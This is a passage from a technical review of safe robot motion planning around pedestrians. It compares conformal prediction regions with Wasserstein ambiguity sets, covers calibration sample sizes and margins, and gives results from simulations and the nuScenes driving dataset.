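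In simulations with eight pedestrians, trips averaged 46.8 seconds when the planner enforced the regions through very high penalties and 28.8 seconds when it planned first and checked afterwards. The average closest distance to a pedestrian was 0.65 metres with the penalties and 0.56 metres with the check.

### One region for every path

As long as the pedestrian ignores the robot, the robot's path doesn't affect whether the region contains her. That depends on her motion, the predictor and the calibration log. When the region contains her, every path that avoids it is safe. As with an ambiguity set, the planner can therefore search through many paths without increasing the probability of failure.

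For the same reason, the designer can change the planner without recalibrating. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, added regions to controllers that had already learned to navigate by trial and error. They trained a second neural network to follow the controller's intended path while staying out of the regions. In simulation, this reduced one controller's collisions by 80%. But the network learns to avoid the regions through penalties in training, so its path may still enter one, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

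*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo et al., 2025) uses conformal regions in a search over a grid of places and times. The search can set a different confidence level for each point on the path. The paper proves that the failure probability of the whole trip is at most the sum of the failure probabilities allowed at each point.

This flexibility weakens the argument, because the region now depends on the plan. The theorem assumes that a 90% region still contains the truth 90% of the time even when the search chose that level. If the search selects the 90% level mainly in crowded places, and predictions are worse there, the region could contain the truth less than 90% of the time. Fixing the levels in advance avoids this problem.

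### The CARLA street crossing

Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, at an intersection where four pedestrians walked between random points at random speeds. They recorded 2,600 trajectories and used 1,000 for training a neural network predictor, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds. The planner updated the car's plan twice a second, with a five-second horizon and a risk level of 5% for the whole trip.

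If the test runs were independent, one violation in 100 gives 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 4.7%, just under the limit. Calibration also used only 1,500 trajectories, compared with 100 million samples in the benchmark of *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, but the conformal guarantee is weaker because it is only marginal.

The tested controller had smaller margins than the theorem requires because of its slack variables and the way its radii were chosen. A 30-second run has 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the 5% among only 30 because they had a limited number of calibration trajectories. Over all 60 steps, radii calibrated this way guarantee 90% rather than 95%. For each look-ahead time, the radii were similar throughout the run, so the controller always used the smallest one.

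The result is therefore weak evidence for the theorem, but it suggests that the full margins would have been generous. The regions one step ahead contained the true positions 99.985% of the time, when 99.83% would have been enough, so they missed about a tenth as often as allowed.

### Conformal planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners still use this design. Yang, Lee and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, simulated a robot among 40 moving obstacles that ignored it, with a risk level of 5%. They compared a large neural network predictor with a small one over 500 episodes each. With 60 milliseconds for predictions in each planning cycle, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 97.4% of episodes with the large network and 95.8% with the small one. Successful trips averaged 169.9 steps with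 the large network and 194.9 with the small one.

The small network's larger regions protected the robot about as well but led to longer detours. Yang and colleagues also prove that enlarging the regions can never reduce the minimum arrival time, since any path that avoids the larger regions also avoids the smaller ones.

A good predictor can still be the wrong choice if it is slow. With only 30 milliseconds per cycle, the large network couldn't process every obstacle, so the planner ignored those with the lowest estimated risk. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these obstacles because they have no region. The planner's success rate fell to 71% with the large network, compared with 93.8% with the small one.

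*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) applied conformal regions to a simulated robot that balances on a single ball. The robot has to lean before it can accelerate, so it can't swerve at the last moment. The obstacles were discs that changed speed and direction at random. The robot predicted their motion by fitting a constant velocity to the last five observations, and it replanned ten times a second, looking 2.5 seconds ahead.

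Vu and Nguyen calibrated on 200 simulated obstacle trajectories, scoring predictions at 20 moments in each, with a target of 90% coverage per time step. The radius grew from 1.7 cm for the current position to 18 cm one second ahead and 61 cm at 2.5 seconds. Exchangeability held only approximately because scores from the same trajectory are related. Even so, coverage on new trajectories was between 89.3% and 91.0% at every step.

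The table compares results from 30 random scenarios, each with two obstacles, for the conformal planner, one that treated the predictions as exact, and one that was given the obstacles' true future positions. Closest distance is the smallest gap between the robot and an obstacle during a run.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Median closest distance | Replans that had to relax a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
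| Knows the true future | 0 of 30 | 13.1 cm | 0 of 7,200 |
| Trusts the predictions | 7 of 30 | 6.5 cm | 392 of 7,200 |
| Adds conformal regions | 0 of 30 | 28.0 cm | 329 of 7,200 |

The regions prevented all seven collisions, and the typical closest distance was 15 cm greater than with perfect foresight. They increased the median planning time only from 18 to 22 milliseconds. Zero collisions in 30 independent runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The planner also had to relax a constraint in 4.6% of its replans, and the safety argument doesn't cover those replans.

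Regions that miss 10% of the time still led to no collisions because a miss is dangerous only if the obstacle is closer to the robot than predicted. The robot can also usually correct for a bad long-range prediction before it matters.

In a longer test, a single 90-second run around a closed path with three obstacles, the planner that treated its predictions as correct hit obstacles three times. The conformal planner hit one once, overlapping it by 3.7 cm for about 0.6 seconds. It also completed 1.96 laps compared with 1.72, so the extra clearance didn't slow it down. Vu and Nguyen attribute its collision to the guarantee's scope, which covers each time step and obstacle separately. They note that a guarantee for the whole run would need larger radii, which they did not test.

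## The case for combining the two

A designer can combine the two methods, because each supplies something the other lacks. An ambiguity set lets a planner compare plans by their collision probabilities, but few designers have a certified radius for it. Conformal calibration produces guaranteed thresholds, so it might provide that radius.

The difficulty is that the usual conformal guarantee is about outcomes, whereas an ambiguity set has to contain a distribution.

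### Covering an outcome or a distribution

Suppose a robot works equally often on ten pavements, with a 95% prediction region around each pedestrian. On nine pavements, every pedestrian stays inside the region. On the tenth, outside a school, half of them leave it. Across all ten pavements, the region contains the next pedestrian 95% of the time, so it meets its target despite failing half the time outside the school.

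An ambiguity set can instead be built to contain, with probability at least 1 − β, the distribution for the pavement the robot is on. When it does, any plan that passes the check has a collision probability of at most δ on that pavement. If β is 0.05, the set has to include the school's distribution, because the school accounts for a tenth of all trips.

This guarantee needs more data because a distribution can't be observed directly. One encounter is enough to score a predicted position, since the robot can see where the pedestrian went. To score a predicted distribution, the designer needs many encounters from the same pavement or an assumption that replaces them.

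Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, avoid this problem by working directly with outcomes. They build a conformal region around any forecast, optimise against the worst outcome in it, and calculate how much performance is lost as reliability increases. For convex problems in which only the objective is uncertain, the rate of loss as coverage rises equals the rate of loss as the region grows, divided by the density of scores at the region's edge. Scores are sparse in the tail, so one more percentage point of coverage there requires a much larger region.

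### Calibrating a radius across many environments

A Wasserstein ball can be centred on something other than the recorded data. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, shows that any centre is valid if the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. A predictive model can then supply the centre, and split conformal calibration can set the radius.

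Each calibration case is now a whole environment. For a delivery robot, the calibration set might consist of 99 pavements on which the designer knows the true distribution of prediction errors. With β = 0.1, the steps are:

1. On each pavement, predict the distribution of errors from a short log. This is the centre of the ball.
2. Measure the Wasserstein distance from the centre to the true distribution, which is the smallest radius that would have worked.
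3. Subtract the radius predicted by a second model, trained on other pavements, from features such as the length of the log. The difference is the score.
4. On a new pavement, add the 90th smallest score to the predicted radius.

If the second model predicts 15 cm for the new pavement and the 90th smallest score is 4 cm, the radius is 19 cm. The ranking argument for single encounters also applies to pavements, so if they are exchangeable, the ball contains the new pavement's distribution with probability at least 90%. The radius is based on how far off the centres were for the calibration pavements, so the designer doesn't need to know how large an unseen error could be.

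Guo acknowledges that the second step is impossible in an ordinary application with a single environment. The step requires simulated environments with known distributions, repeated real environments, or a substitute for the true distance whose error the designer can bound. A thousand encounters on one pavement count as one calibration case, and 95% confidence requires at least 19 cases. Guo's test on real investment portfolios had only 12, so the conformal radius was infinite.

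One simulated test used the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. The table shows averages over 25,000 tasks with a 95% target. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best order for the true demand distribution.

| Centre and radius | Balls containing the true distribution | Mean radius | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data, radius from resampling | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
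| Learned centre, uncalibrated learned radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned centre, conformal radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The conformal radius met its target, but so did the uncalibrated one. The 95.5% is also an average over 25 combinations of demand distribution and sample size, and coverage in individual combinations ranged from 84.4% to 98.3%.

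In the newsvendor problem, regret depended only on the centre, because a larger radius adds the same amount to the worst-case cost of every order and so doesn't change which order is best. But a larger radius forces a robot with a chance constraint further from the obstacle, so the newsvendor results are weak evidence about how calibrated radii would affect its path.

Calibration made more difference in a test on 4,000 simulated portfolios, where it raised the share of balls containing the true distribution from 80.9% to 95.3% while increasing the mean radius only from 0.130 to 0.138. These shares rely on an approximate Wasserstein distance, which differed from the exact value by an average of 25% in the ten cases Guo could compare. Regret was practically the same for every method. The balls around the recorded data never contained the true distribution, but their upper bound on the cost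 held in every task.

A ball can thus fail to contain the true distribution and still give a valid bound for the chosen decision. Guo proves that a radius calibrated only to make this bound valid is never larger than one calibrated to cover the distribution, and it may be smaller. However, a planner that used the smaller radius would no longer have a guarantee that holds for all plans simultaneously. The radius also depends on the cost function and the available decisions, so the planner would have to recalibrate it when the obstacles or the goal changed.

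Guo concludes that calibration can make decisions more reliable but does not guarantee smaller radii or better decisions. The gain in reliability depends on the new environment resembling those used for calibration. In another simulation, calibrated balls around a neural network's predictions contained the distribution 94.7% of the time in familiar conditions, but only 19.4% when Guo deliberately made the predictive model wrong for the test cases.

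### Building the set from conformal regions

*Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) assumes that every case has its own hidden distribution and needs only one outcome from each. Two pedestrians may look identical to the robot's sensors, although one is about to cross and the other is waiting for a bus. The robot can learn from a log of such encounters how pedestrians behave on average, but it can't learn which kind it will meet next, however long the log is.

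Their construction starts with a conformal region that misses the next outcome with probability at most γ. Let M be the probability that the next pedestrian's own distribution assigns to positions outside this region. Nobody observes M, and it varies between pedestrians, but its average is the overall probability of a miss, which is at most γ. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, which gives

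P(M > γ/β) ≤ β

The ambiguity set consists of all distributions that put at most γ/β of their mass outside the region. It therefore contains the next pedestrian's distribution with probability at least 1 − β. With γ = 0.02 and β = 0.2, for example, the set allows up to 10% of the mass outside.

With a single region, a near miss counts the same as a distant one, so Zhang and Zhu use several nested regions. Region k has a miss probability γₖ and a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to one. An outcome incurs a penalty of wₖ/γₖ for each region it falls outside, and the set contains every distribution under which the average penalty is at most 1/β.

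Suppose there are two nested regions, each with weight 0.5, and the miss probability is 0.05 for the inner region and 0.02 for the outer one. An outcome between them has a penalty of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and an outcome outside both has a penalty of 10 + 0.5/0.02 = 35. With β = 0.2, the expected penalty can be at most 5. A distribution can therefore put up to half its mass between the two regions, or up to a seventh outside both, if the rest is in the inner region.

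If the distance between two outcomes is the difference between their penalties, this set is a Wasserstein ball of radius 1/β around a point in the innermost region. The confidence the designer wants sets the radius, and the regions determine the geometry. The worst case is also easy to compute, because it only requires choosing how much probability mass to put in each ring between regions, and at most two rings need any mass.

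The theorem requires exchangeable cases and weights chosen without the final calibration data. Although the set contains distributions, its guarantee is only marginal.

Because the bound relies on Markov's inequality, guaranteeing a small risk requires many calibration scores. With confidence 1 − β, a robot that avoids a single region has a collision probability of at most γ/β with the pedestrian in front of it. To be 95% confident that this probability is at most 1%, the designer needs γ = 0.0005. A finite region at that level requires at least 1,999 scores, compared with 99 for an ordinary 99% conformal region.

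Zhang and Zhu tested the method on a newsvendor problem with two products, in which a hidden event changed the demand distribution in about 19% of cases. They set β to 0.2, so the target was 80% coverage of the next distribution. The first two methods in the table were given the exact average distribution.

| Method | Mean regret | Mean cost when the event occurred | Sets containing the next distribution | Mean upper bound on cost |
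|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise for the average distribution | 0.85 | 10.6 | – | – |
| Wasserstein ball around the average | 0.85 | 10.4 | 34.5% | 7.2 |
| Conformal-DRO, one region | 1.62 | 8.5 | 92.7% | 25.8 |
| Conformal-DRO, up to four regions | 1.34 | 8.8 | 94.6% | 21.2 |

With up to four regions, Conformal-DRO cost 11.5% more on average than optimising for the average distribution, but 16.8% less when the hidden event occurred. The Wasserstein ball's low coverage is unsurprising because Zhang and Zhu chose its radius to minimise mean cost.

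The conformal sets were much larger than necessary. They contained the next distribution in 94.6% of cases instead of 80%, and the upper bound on cost averaged 21.2, while the actual cost averaged 4.7. A shop can ignore a loose bound if its order is sensible, but a planner with a chance constraint accepts or rejects plans by their bounds. If it overestimated collision probabilities this much, it would reject many safe plans.

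### Using an ambiguity set to size a region

Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025), in *Risk-Controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combine the methods in the opposite direction, using an ambiguity set to choose the size of a prediction region. Risk-controlling prediction is related to conformal prediction and bounds the expected value of a chosen loss with confidence 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set. If the loss is 1 when the region misses the true value and 0 otherwise, this guarantee is calibration-conditional coverage.

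The usual procedure enlarges the region until the observed miss rate plus an allowance for sampling error, often from Hoeffding's inequality, is at most δ. Iutzeler and Mazoyer instead enlarge it until the miss rate is at most δ under every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the calibration data. When only the outcomes can move, the worst distribution moves the points nearest the region's edge across it, much as the worst distribution for a planned path moves the nearest samples into the obstacle.

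Iutzeler and Mazoyer prove that a large enough radius gives the guarantee, and that any additional radius protects against a distribution shift of the same size. The guarantee holds for all regions and predictors at once, so the designer can train the predictor and calibrate the region on the same data. But the theorem doesn't give a computable radius, and the radius it requires shrinks slowly when the data have many dimensions. In their experiments, they used a radius proportional to 1/√K with a constant they chose themselves, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the resulting regions.

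On simulated regression data with 250 calibration points, these regions were smaller than those from Hoeffding's inequality and still met the coverage target. Hoeffding's inequality is an easy benchmark to beat, because with δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05 it lets the region miss only 5 of the 250 points, while the exact Beta law for sorted scores allows 16 and requires no radius. The better reasons to use a ball are the shared training data and the protection against shift. Wang's *Robust Inference via Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* also seeks protection against shift, by widening conformal intervals so that they stay valid across an ambiguity set.

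### From inventory to planning

None of these experiments involved a robot, a vehicle or an obstacle. Guo's method was tested only on inventory and portfolio problems, Conformal-DRO only on inventory and simple synthetic examples, and Iutzeler and Mazoyer's method only on synthetic regression. Zhao and colleagues tested their region-based method on a knapsack problem and grocery stock.

A conformal radius might set the size of the Wasserstein balls in the planner of Figueiredo and colleagues. The planner sizes them with binomial confidence intervals, which need samples from only one environment, whereas Guo's calibration needs many environments.

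A company with robots in dozens of cities might have enough environments if it treated each city's full log as the true distribution there. Under Guo's theory, if the logs understate the true distance in up to 3% of cities, a 95% guarantee drops to 92%. A simulator could supply thousands of environments with known distributions, but the guarantee would extend to a real pavement only if that pavement were exchangeable with the simulated ones.

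## How much margin each adds when data are limited

Most designers have a single log from a single environment, so they must choose between the two methods. Long and colleagues compare them on the simplest version of the problem, in which each recorded encounter gives one score and the next encounter comes from the same distribution. Both methods must meet the calibration-conditional standard with confidence 1 − β.

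Suppose the log holds 1,000 scores, with δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The 900th smallest score is the empirical 0.9-quantile, but in about half of all logs it is lower than the true quantile. Conformal prediction corrects for this by raising the quantile level, which means using the 916th or 940th score, depending on the formula. The Wasserstein method keeps the 900th score and adds a fixed distance to it.

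Moving up 16 places in the ranked errors may add a few millimetres to the margin if the errors there are close together, or a metre if they are far apart. A fixed distance adds the same margin in both cases, but the designer has to know what distance is enough.

### How far up the list to go

Assume that the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, and use the j-th smallest of K scores as the threshold. The threshold is too low exactly when at least j of the recorded scores lie below the true quantile. Each score does so with probability 1 − δ, so the number N that do follows a binomial distribution with K trials. The designer needs the smallest j for which

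P(N ≥ j) ≤ β

With 1,000 scores, the exact correction gives j = 916, for which about 4.9% of logs produce a threshold that is too low. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the condition and proves that no smaller j is enough for continuous scores.

Many papers use a simpler formula. Hoeffding's inequality says that the share of scores below the true quantile exceeds 1 − δ by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2Kε²). Setting this equal to β gives

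ε = √(ln(1/β) / (2K))

and the designer reads the log at level 1 − δ + ε instead of 1 − δ. With 1,000 scores, ε is 0.039, and rounding up leads to the 940th score.

Hoeffding's formula is valid for every distribution, but it is more conservative than necessary. The 940th score is too low in fewer than one log in 100,000, when the designer was willing to accept one in 20. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how much less a rare event varies from sample to sample than a coin toss does. A third correction, based on Bernstein's inequality, does, and it gives the 932nd score. Its main advantage over the exact correction is an explicit formula, which makes it easier to divide a risk budget among several constraints.

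### The link to scenario optimisation

The exact correction is older than conformal prediction. In 1941, Samuel Wilks worked out how many samples a manufacturer needs for the sample's extremes to bound most future output. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes split conformal prediction as a conditional version of Wilks's method, because it fixes the predictor and then applies the method to scores.

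Control engineers reached the same law through scenario optimisation, which looks for the best decision that satisfies a constraint in every recorded case except r that the designer discards. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that choosing a conformal threshold is the simplest problem of this kind. The decision is a single number, and once the designer discards the r largest scores, the best choice is the largest score left. The probability that a new score exceeds this threshold follows a Beta(r + 1, K − r) distribution, which is the earlier coverage law stated in terms of miscoverage.

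A scenario planner can also optimise the path directly, without a score. If the problem is convex and the designer discards none of the K recorded encounters, a path with d adjustable numbers violates the constraint with an average probability of at most d/(K + 1). With 20 adjustable numbers and 999 encounters, that is 2%. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) explains this bound in conformal terms. A new case can violate the constraint only if, had it been in the log, it would have been discarded or been one of the few cases that determined the decision.

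The scenario planner's bound applies only to the path that the optimisation returns, whereas a conformal region or an ambiguity set covers every path that passes the check. However, the scenario planner doesn't leave extra room for errors that are harmless to its path. Calafiore's argument works without convexity, but it needs a limit on the number of cases that determine the path. A planner that chooses between passing left and right may not have a useful limit.

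Calafiore also considers a designer who calibrates several thresholds, for example one for each time step. The risk levels then add up, as do the chances that the log gives too low a threshold. If the designer divides both equally over a ten-step trip with a total risk of 10% and 95% confidence, each step has δ = 0.01 and β = 0.005. Each step then needs at least 528 recorded trips for a finite threshold. If the designer instead scores each trip by its largest weighted error, as Cleaveland and colleagues do, 29 trips are enough. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses scenario theory to calibrate several variables together.

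### A certified radius for one score

Long and colleagues use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits the largest distance that probability mass moves, whereas the Wasserstein balls in earlier sections limited the average. A ball of radius r then contains every distribution formed by moving each part of the log's mass by at most r. In the worst of these, every score is higher by r, so the robust threshold is the log's quantile plus r.

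The radius comes from comparing two cumulative curves, one for the log and one for the true distribution. Each curve gives the probability of a score at or below a given value.

1. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with confidence at least 1 − β, the heights of the two curves differ by at most t = √(ln(2/β)/(2K)) everywhere.
2. Suppose the true density is at least m over the whole range of possible scores. The true curve then climbs by at least m per metre, so a vertical gap of t corresponds to a horizontal gap of at most t/m.
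3. For a single score, the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest horizontal gap between the curves.

The certified radius is therefore

r = (1/m) √(ln(2/β) / (2K))

*On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2018) proves this bound for scores between 0 and 1.

Suppose a pedestrian predictor's errors never exceed 2 metres and have a true 0.9-quantile of 1.6 metres. The error density is 0.5 per metre around that quantile and 0.1 per metre where errors are rarest. With 1,000 scores and β = 0.05, the Hoeffding correction adds about 8 cm to the threshold and the exact correction adds about 3 cm. The certified radius is 43 cm, which raises the threshold to about 2.03 metres, above the largest possible error.

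If the scores have no upper limit, no finite ∞-Wasserstein radius around the log can include the true distribution, because part of that distribution always lies arbitrarily far beyond the largest recorded score. Replacing the log with a fitted model may not help. *Posterior asymptotics in Wasserstein metrics on the real line* (2020) gives the example of two Student's t-distributions with different degrees of freedom, which are infinitely far apart in ∞-Wasserstein distance. For the faulty tracker from earlier, the radius would be finite but too large to be useful, at nearly a kilometre, if the log happened to contain no malfunction.

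A gap in the middle of the error range can also keep the distance large. Suppose pedestrians either keep walking, with errors below a third of a metre, or turn around, with errors between two thirds of a metre and one metre. The log will almost never contain the two behaviours in exactly their true proportions. Some probability mass then has to move across the gap, so the distance cannot fall below a third of a metre however much data the designer collects. The gap affects the conformal threshold only if the quantile lies at its edge.

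The extra margin comes mainly from converting probability to metres. A designer could instead define the ambiguity set as all distributions whose cumulative curves stay within t of the log's curve. This set needs no assumption about density. Its worst-case quantile is the log's quantile at level 1 − δ + t, which matches the Hoeffding threshold except that ln(2/β) replaces ln(1/β). The larger margin in this comparison therefore comes from measuring distance with this Wasserstein metric, and planning against a set of distributions does not always require a margin that large.

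### What remains when the log is large

As the log grows, both thresholds approach the true quantile. Long and colleagues prove that the variance of the error is the same for both, about δ(1 − δ)/(Kf²), where f is the density at the true quantile. What differs is how far above the true quantile the thresholds lie on average. For δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the offsets are approximately:

| Threshold | General offset | Offset at δ = 0.1, β = 0.05 |
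|---|---|---|
| Conformal, exact | z √(δ(1 − δ)) / (f√K) | 0.49 / (f√K) |
| Conformal, Hoeffding | √(ln(1/β)/2) / (f√K) | 1.22 / (f√K) |
| Robust, certified | √(ln(2/β)/2) / (m√K) | 1.36 / (m√K) |

Here z is the (1 − β)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.64 for β = 0.05. The first row follows from the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, and the other two come from Long and colleagues.

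The conformal offset depends on f, the density of errors near the threshold, while the certified robust offset depends on m, the lowest density anywhere in the range. Since m can't exceed f, the certified offset is always at least as large as the conformal offset.

The uniform distribution is the robust method's best case, because its density is the same everywhere. Even for this distribution, the certified offset is 11% larger than Hoeffding's and about 2.8 times the exact correction's. A designer would need seven to eight times as much data to reduce it to the exact correction's offset. If the density in the emptiest region is a tenth of the density at the quantile, the certified offset becomes ten times larger.

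### What a short log can support

The calibration-conditional standard also requires more scores for a finite conformal threshold. Under the exact correction, the largest finite threshold is the largest recorded score, which is below the true quantile with probability (1 − δ)ᴷ. A finite threshold therefore requires (1 − δ)ᴷ ≤ β. The table compares the minimum number of scores for β = 0.05 with the minimum for marginal coverage.

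| Risk level δ | Marginal coverage only | Exact | Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 14 | 86 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 | 172 | 170 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 343 | 639 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | 1,712 | 15,178 |

With the exact correction, the stronger guarantee takes about three times as many scores as marginal coverage. It takes more than 150 times as many with Hoeffding's formula at a risk level δ of 1%. Reducing δ by a factor of ten multiplies the Hoeffding requirement by roughly a hundred, because the correction ε can't exceed δ and shrinks only with the square root of the number of scores. A log of 1,000 encounters is too small to support a 99% region under Hoeffding's formula, but it is large enough with the exact correction.

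*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which compares methods for bounding the states a system can reach, avoids this problem by computing the calibration size from the inverse of the Beta distribution.

The robust threshold is finite for every log, even one with a single score. Long and colleagues consider this an advantage and recommend the method when the log is too short for a conformal threshold. But a finite threshold can still be useless. Because total probability is 1, the lower bound m limits the range of possible scores to a width of at most 1/m, without any statistics. With a single score and β = 0.05, the certified radius is 1.36/m, which is larger than that whole range.

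The same reasoning shows how much data it takes to overcome this problem. The scores above the true quantile have total probability δ and density at least m, so the quantile is at most δ/m below the largest possible score. The certified radius is larger than δ/m until K exceeds ln(2/β)/(2δ²), which is 184 for δ = 0.1 and about 18,400 for δ = 0.01. If a shorter log's own quantile is roughly right, the robust threshold is therefore at or above the largest possible score, which a designer who knew the range could have used without any data. The certified robust threshold needs more data to become informative than even Hoeffding's conformal threshold needs to become finite.

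A tuned radius can be smaller, but tuning it requires information from outside the log. In simulations by Long and colleagues, the tuned threshold for ten uniform scores averaged 1.125, although a uniform score cannot exceed 1. For a single exponential score, it averaged 7.0, about three times the true quantile. A designer with 15 encounters might still benefit from borrowing a radius from a similar robot or an earlier version of the predictor, but the plan's safety would then depend on how closely that robot or predictor matches the current one.

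### Heavier tails

Long and colleagues ran 500 simulated calibrations for each of five score distributions. With 1,000 scores, the conformal thresholds exceeded the true quantile by 4% to 22%, and the tuned robust thresholds exceeded it by 3% to 10%. The conformal overshoot was largest for the normal and exponential distributions, which have the longest upper tails of the five. This supports the idea that adding a distance produces less excess margin than the conformal correction when large scores are sparse.

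The conformal thresholds in that comparison use Hoeffding's formula. The table adds the exact correction, computed from the average position of the 916th smallest score, and the certified robust threshold where the radius formula applies. All thresholds use δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

| Score distribution | True quantile | Conformal, exact | Robust, tuned | Conformal, Hoeffding | Robust, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
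| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.931 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.804 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.851 | – |
| Normal, cut off at ±1 | 0.749 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Normal | 1.282 | 1.375 | 1.404 | 1.550 | – |
| Exponential | 2.30 | 2.47 | 2.48 | 2.80 | – |

The exact conformal method gives the lowest threshold of the four methods in every row. For the exponential distribution, its threshold exceeds the true quantile by about 7%, compared with 8% for the tuned robust method and 22% for Hoeffding's. The robust method's apparent advantage at this sample size therefore comes mostly from comparing it with a loose inequality. Long and colleagues make this distinction in one place, where they say that the robust method is tighter than the *relaxed* corrections on heavier tails.

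With 100 scores, the exact conformal threshold is still lower on average for the three bounded distributions, but the tuned robust threshold is lower for the exponential and normal distributions. The exact correction uses the 96th smallest score, which averages 3.10 for the exponential distribution, compared with 2.86 for the robust threshold. For the normal distribution, the averages are about 1.69 and 1.65. Part of the difference arises because a conformal threshold can only move from one ranked score to the next. The 95th smallest exponential score averages 2.90, but it reaches only 94.2% confidence, below the 95% target.

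None of the five distributions is heavy-tailed by the paper's own definition, which requires a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A better test is a Pareto distribution in which the probability of a score above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. Its true 0.9-quantile is 3.16. With 1,000 scores, the Hoeffding threshold averages 4.07 and the exact one 3.45. The smallest fixed distance that meets the target is 0.24, which gives an average threshold of 3.40.

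So the claim is partly true. When large scores become sparser towards the tail, moving up the list means crossing wider gaps between scores, whereas the distance required for the robust method depends on how far the log's quantile might fall below the true one, where scores are closer together. But the gain here is about 1.5%, and the designer can't find the 0.24 without knowing the true distribution.

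An added distance tuned for the wrong distribution can be unsafe. Long and colleagues used 1/√K for the uniform distribution and 6/√K for the exponential. With 1,000 exponential scores, 1/√K would meet the coverage target in only about 61% of logs. The right distance also depends on the units and the predictor. If a new predictor doubles all the errors, a conformal threshold computed from the new log also doubles, but the designer has to retune the added distance.

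### Real driving data

Long and colleagues also compared the methods on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They observed each road user for two seconds, then predicted its position six seconds later by assuming constant speed and heading. The score, the distance between the predicted and true positions, had a median of 9.4 metres and a 0.9-quantile of 23.8 metres across 49,787 trajectories.

They repeated the calibration 1,000 times, each time drawing 1,000 trajectories at random and measuring coverage on the rest. Both δ and β were 0.1, so at least 90% of the calibrations should have reached 90% coverage.

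| Method | Average radius of the region | Average coverage | Calibrations that reached 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 24.0 m | 90.1% | 55% |
| Conformal, exact | 24.8 m | 91.2% | 89% |
| Robust, tuned to 1 m | 24.9 m | 91.3% | 93% |
| Conformal, Bernstein | 26.2 m | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Conformal, Hoeffding | 26.8 m | 93.4% | 100% |
| Robust, tuned to 3 m | 26.9 m | 93.4% | 100% |

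Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which it achieved. Using the exact correction to meet the stronger standard increased the margin by another 80 cm, or about 3%. The exact correction's 89% is within the random variation expected from 1,000 trials, because the correction is designed to reach barely more than 90%.

How much margin the robust method adds compared with the conformal methods depends mostly on how its added distance is tuned. With 3 metres added, the robust region looks as large as Hoeffding's. With 1 metre, it is practically the same size as the exact conformal region and still meets the target. Long and colleagues, however, describe 3 metres as the distance at which it meets the target, and neither distance is certified.

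The conformal threshold minus the quantile of the logged errors gives the equivalent Wasserstein radius, which is the distance a robust designer would have to add to that quantile to get the same region. Here the radius is about 2.9 metres for Hoeffding's correction and 0.9 metres for the exact one. The radius needed for a given increase in level depends on the density of errors near the quantile. On this dataset each metre there contains about 1.2% of the errors, so raising the level by 3.4 percentage points adds about 2.9 metres.

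Long and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point for tuning. It is not a certified radius for an ambiguity set, because the conformal argument controls only one quantile of the distribution. On these data, a certified radius would have to be at least 3.3 metres, even if the density of errors were never lower than it is near the quantile. If the density fell to a tenth of that among the largest errors, the radius would be 33 metres.

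These differences are small next to the 24 metres that the predictor itself requires. A car cannot plan around a disc of that size, whichever correction it uses. The predictor assumes constant speed and heading, which fails whenever a driver turns or brakes, and a better predictor would probably save far more room than a better correction. Random splitting made the calibration and test trajectories exchangeable, so the experiment tests the statistics but not the exchangeability assumption behind them. Long and colleagues examine what happens when that assumption fails in separate experiments on distribution shift.

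### Scores with an upper limit

Some planners predict a category, such as whether a pedestrian will cross or wait. The usual score is then 1 minus the model's probability for the true category, so it can't exceed 1. The prediction set contains every category whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the threshold reaches 1, the set contains all categories and gives the planner no information.

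A finite conformal threshold is always one of the recorded scores, so it can't exceed the highest score in the log. Adding a fixed distance can easily push the threshold past this limit. Long and colleagues tested this on image recognition with 1,000 categories and on exam questions with four possible answers, using 1,000 scores and δ = β = 0.1.

| Task and method | Calibrations that reached 90% coverage | Average set size | Calibrations with an empty guarantee |
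|---|---|---|---|
| Images: conformal, exact | 90.4% | 2.0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| Images: robust, 0.02 added | 90.6% | 2.3 of 1,000 | 0% |
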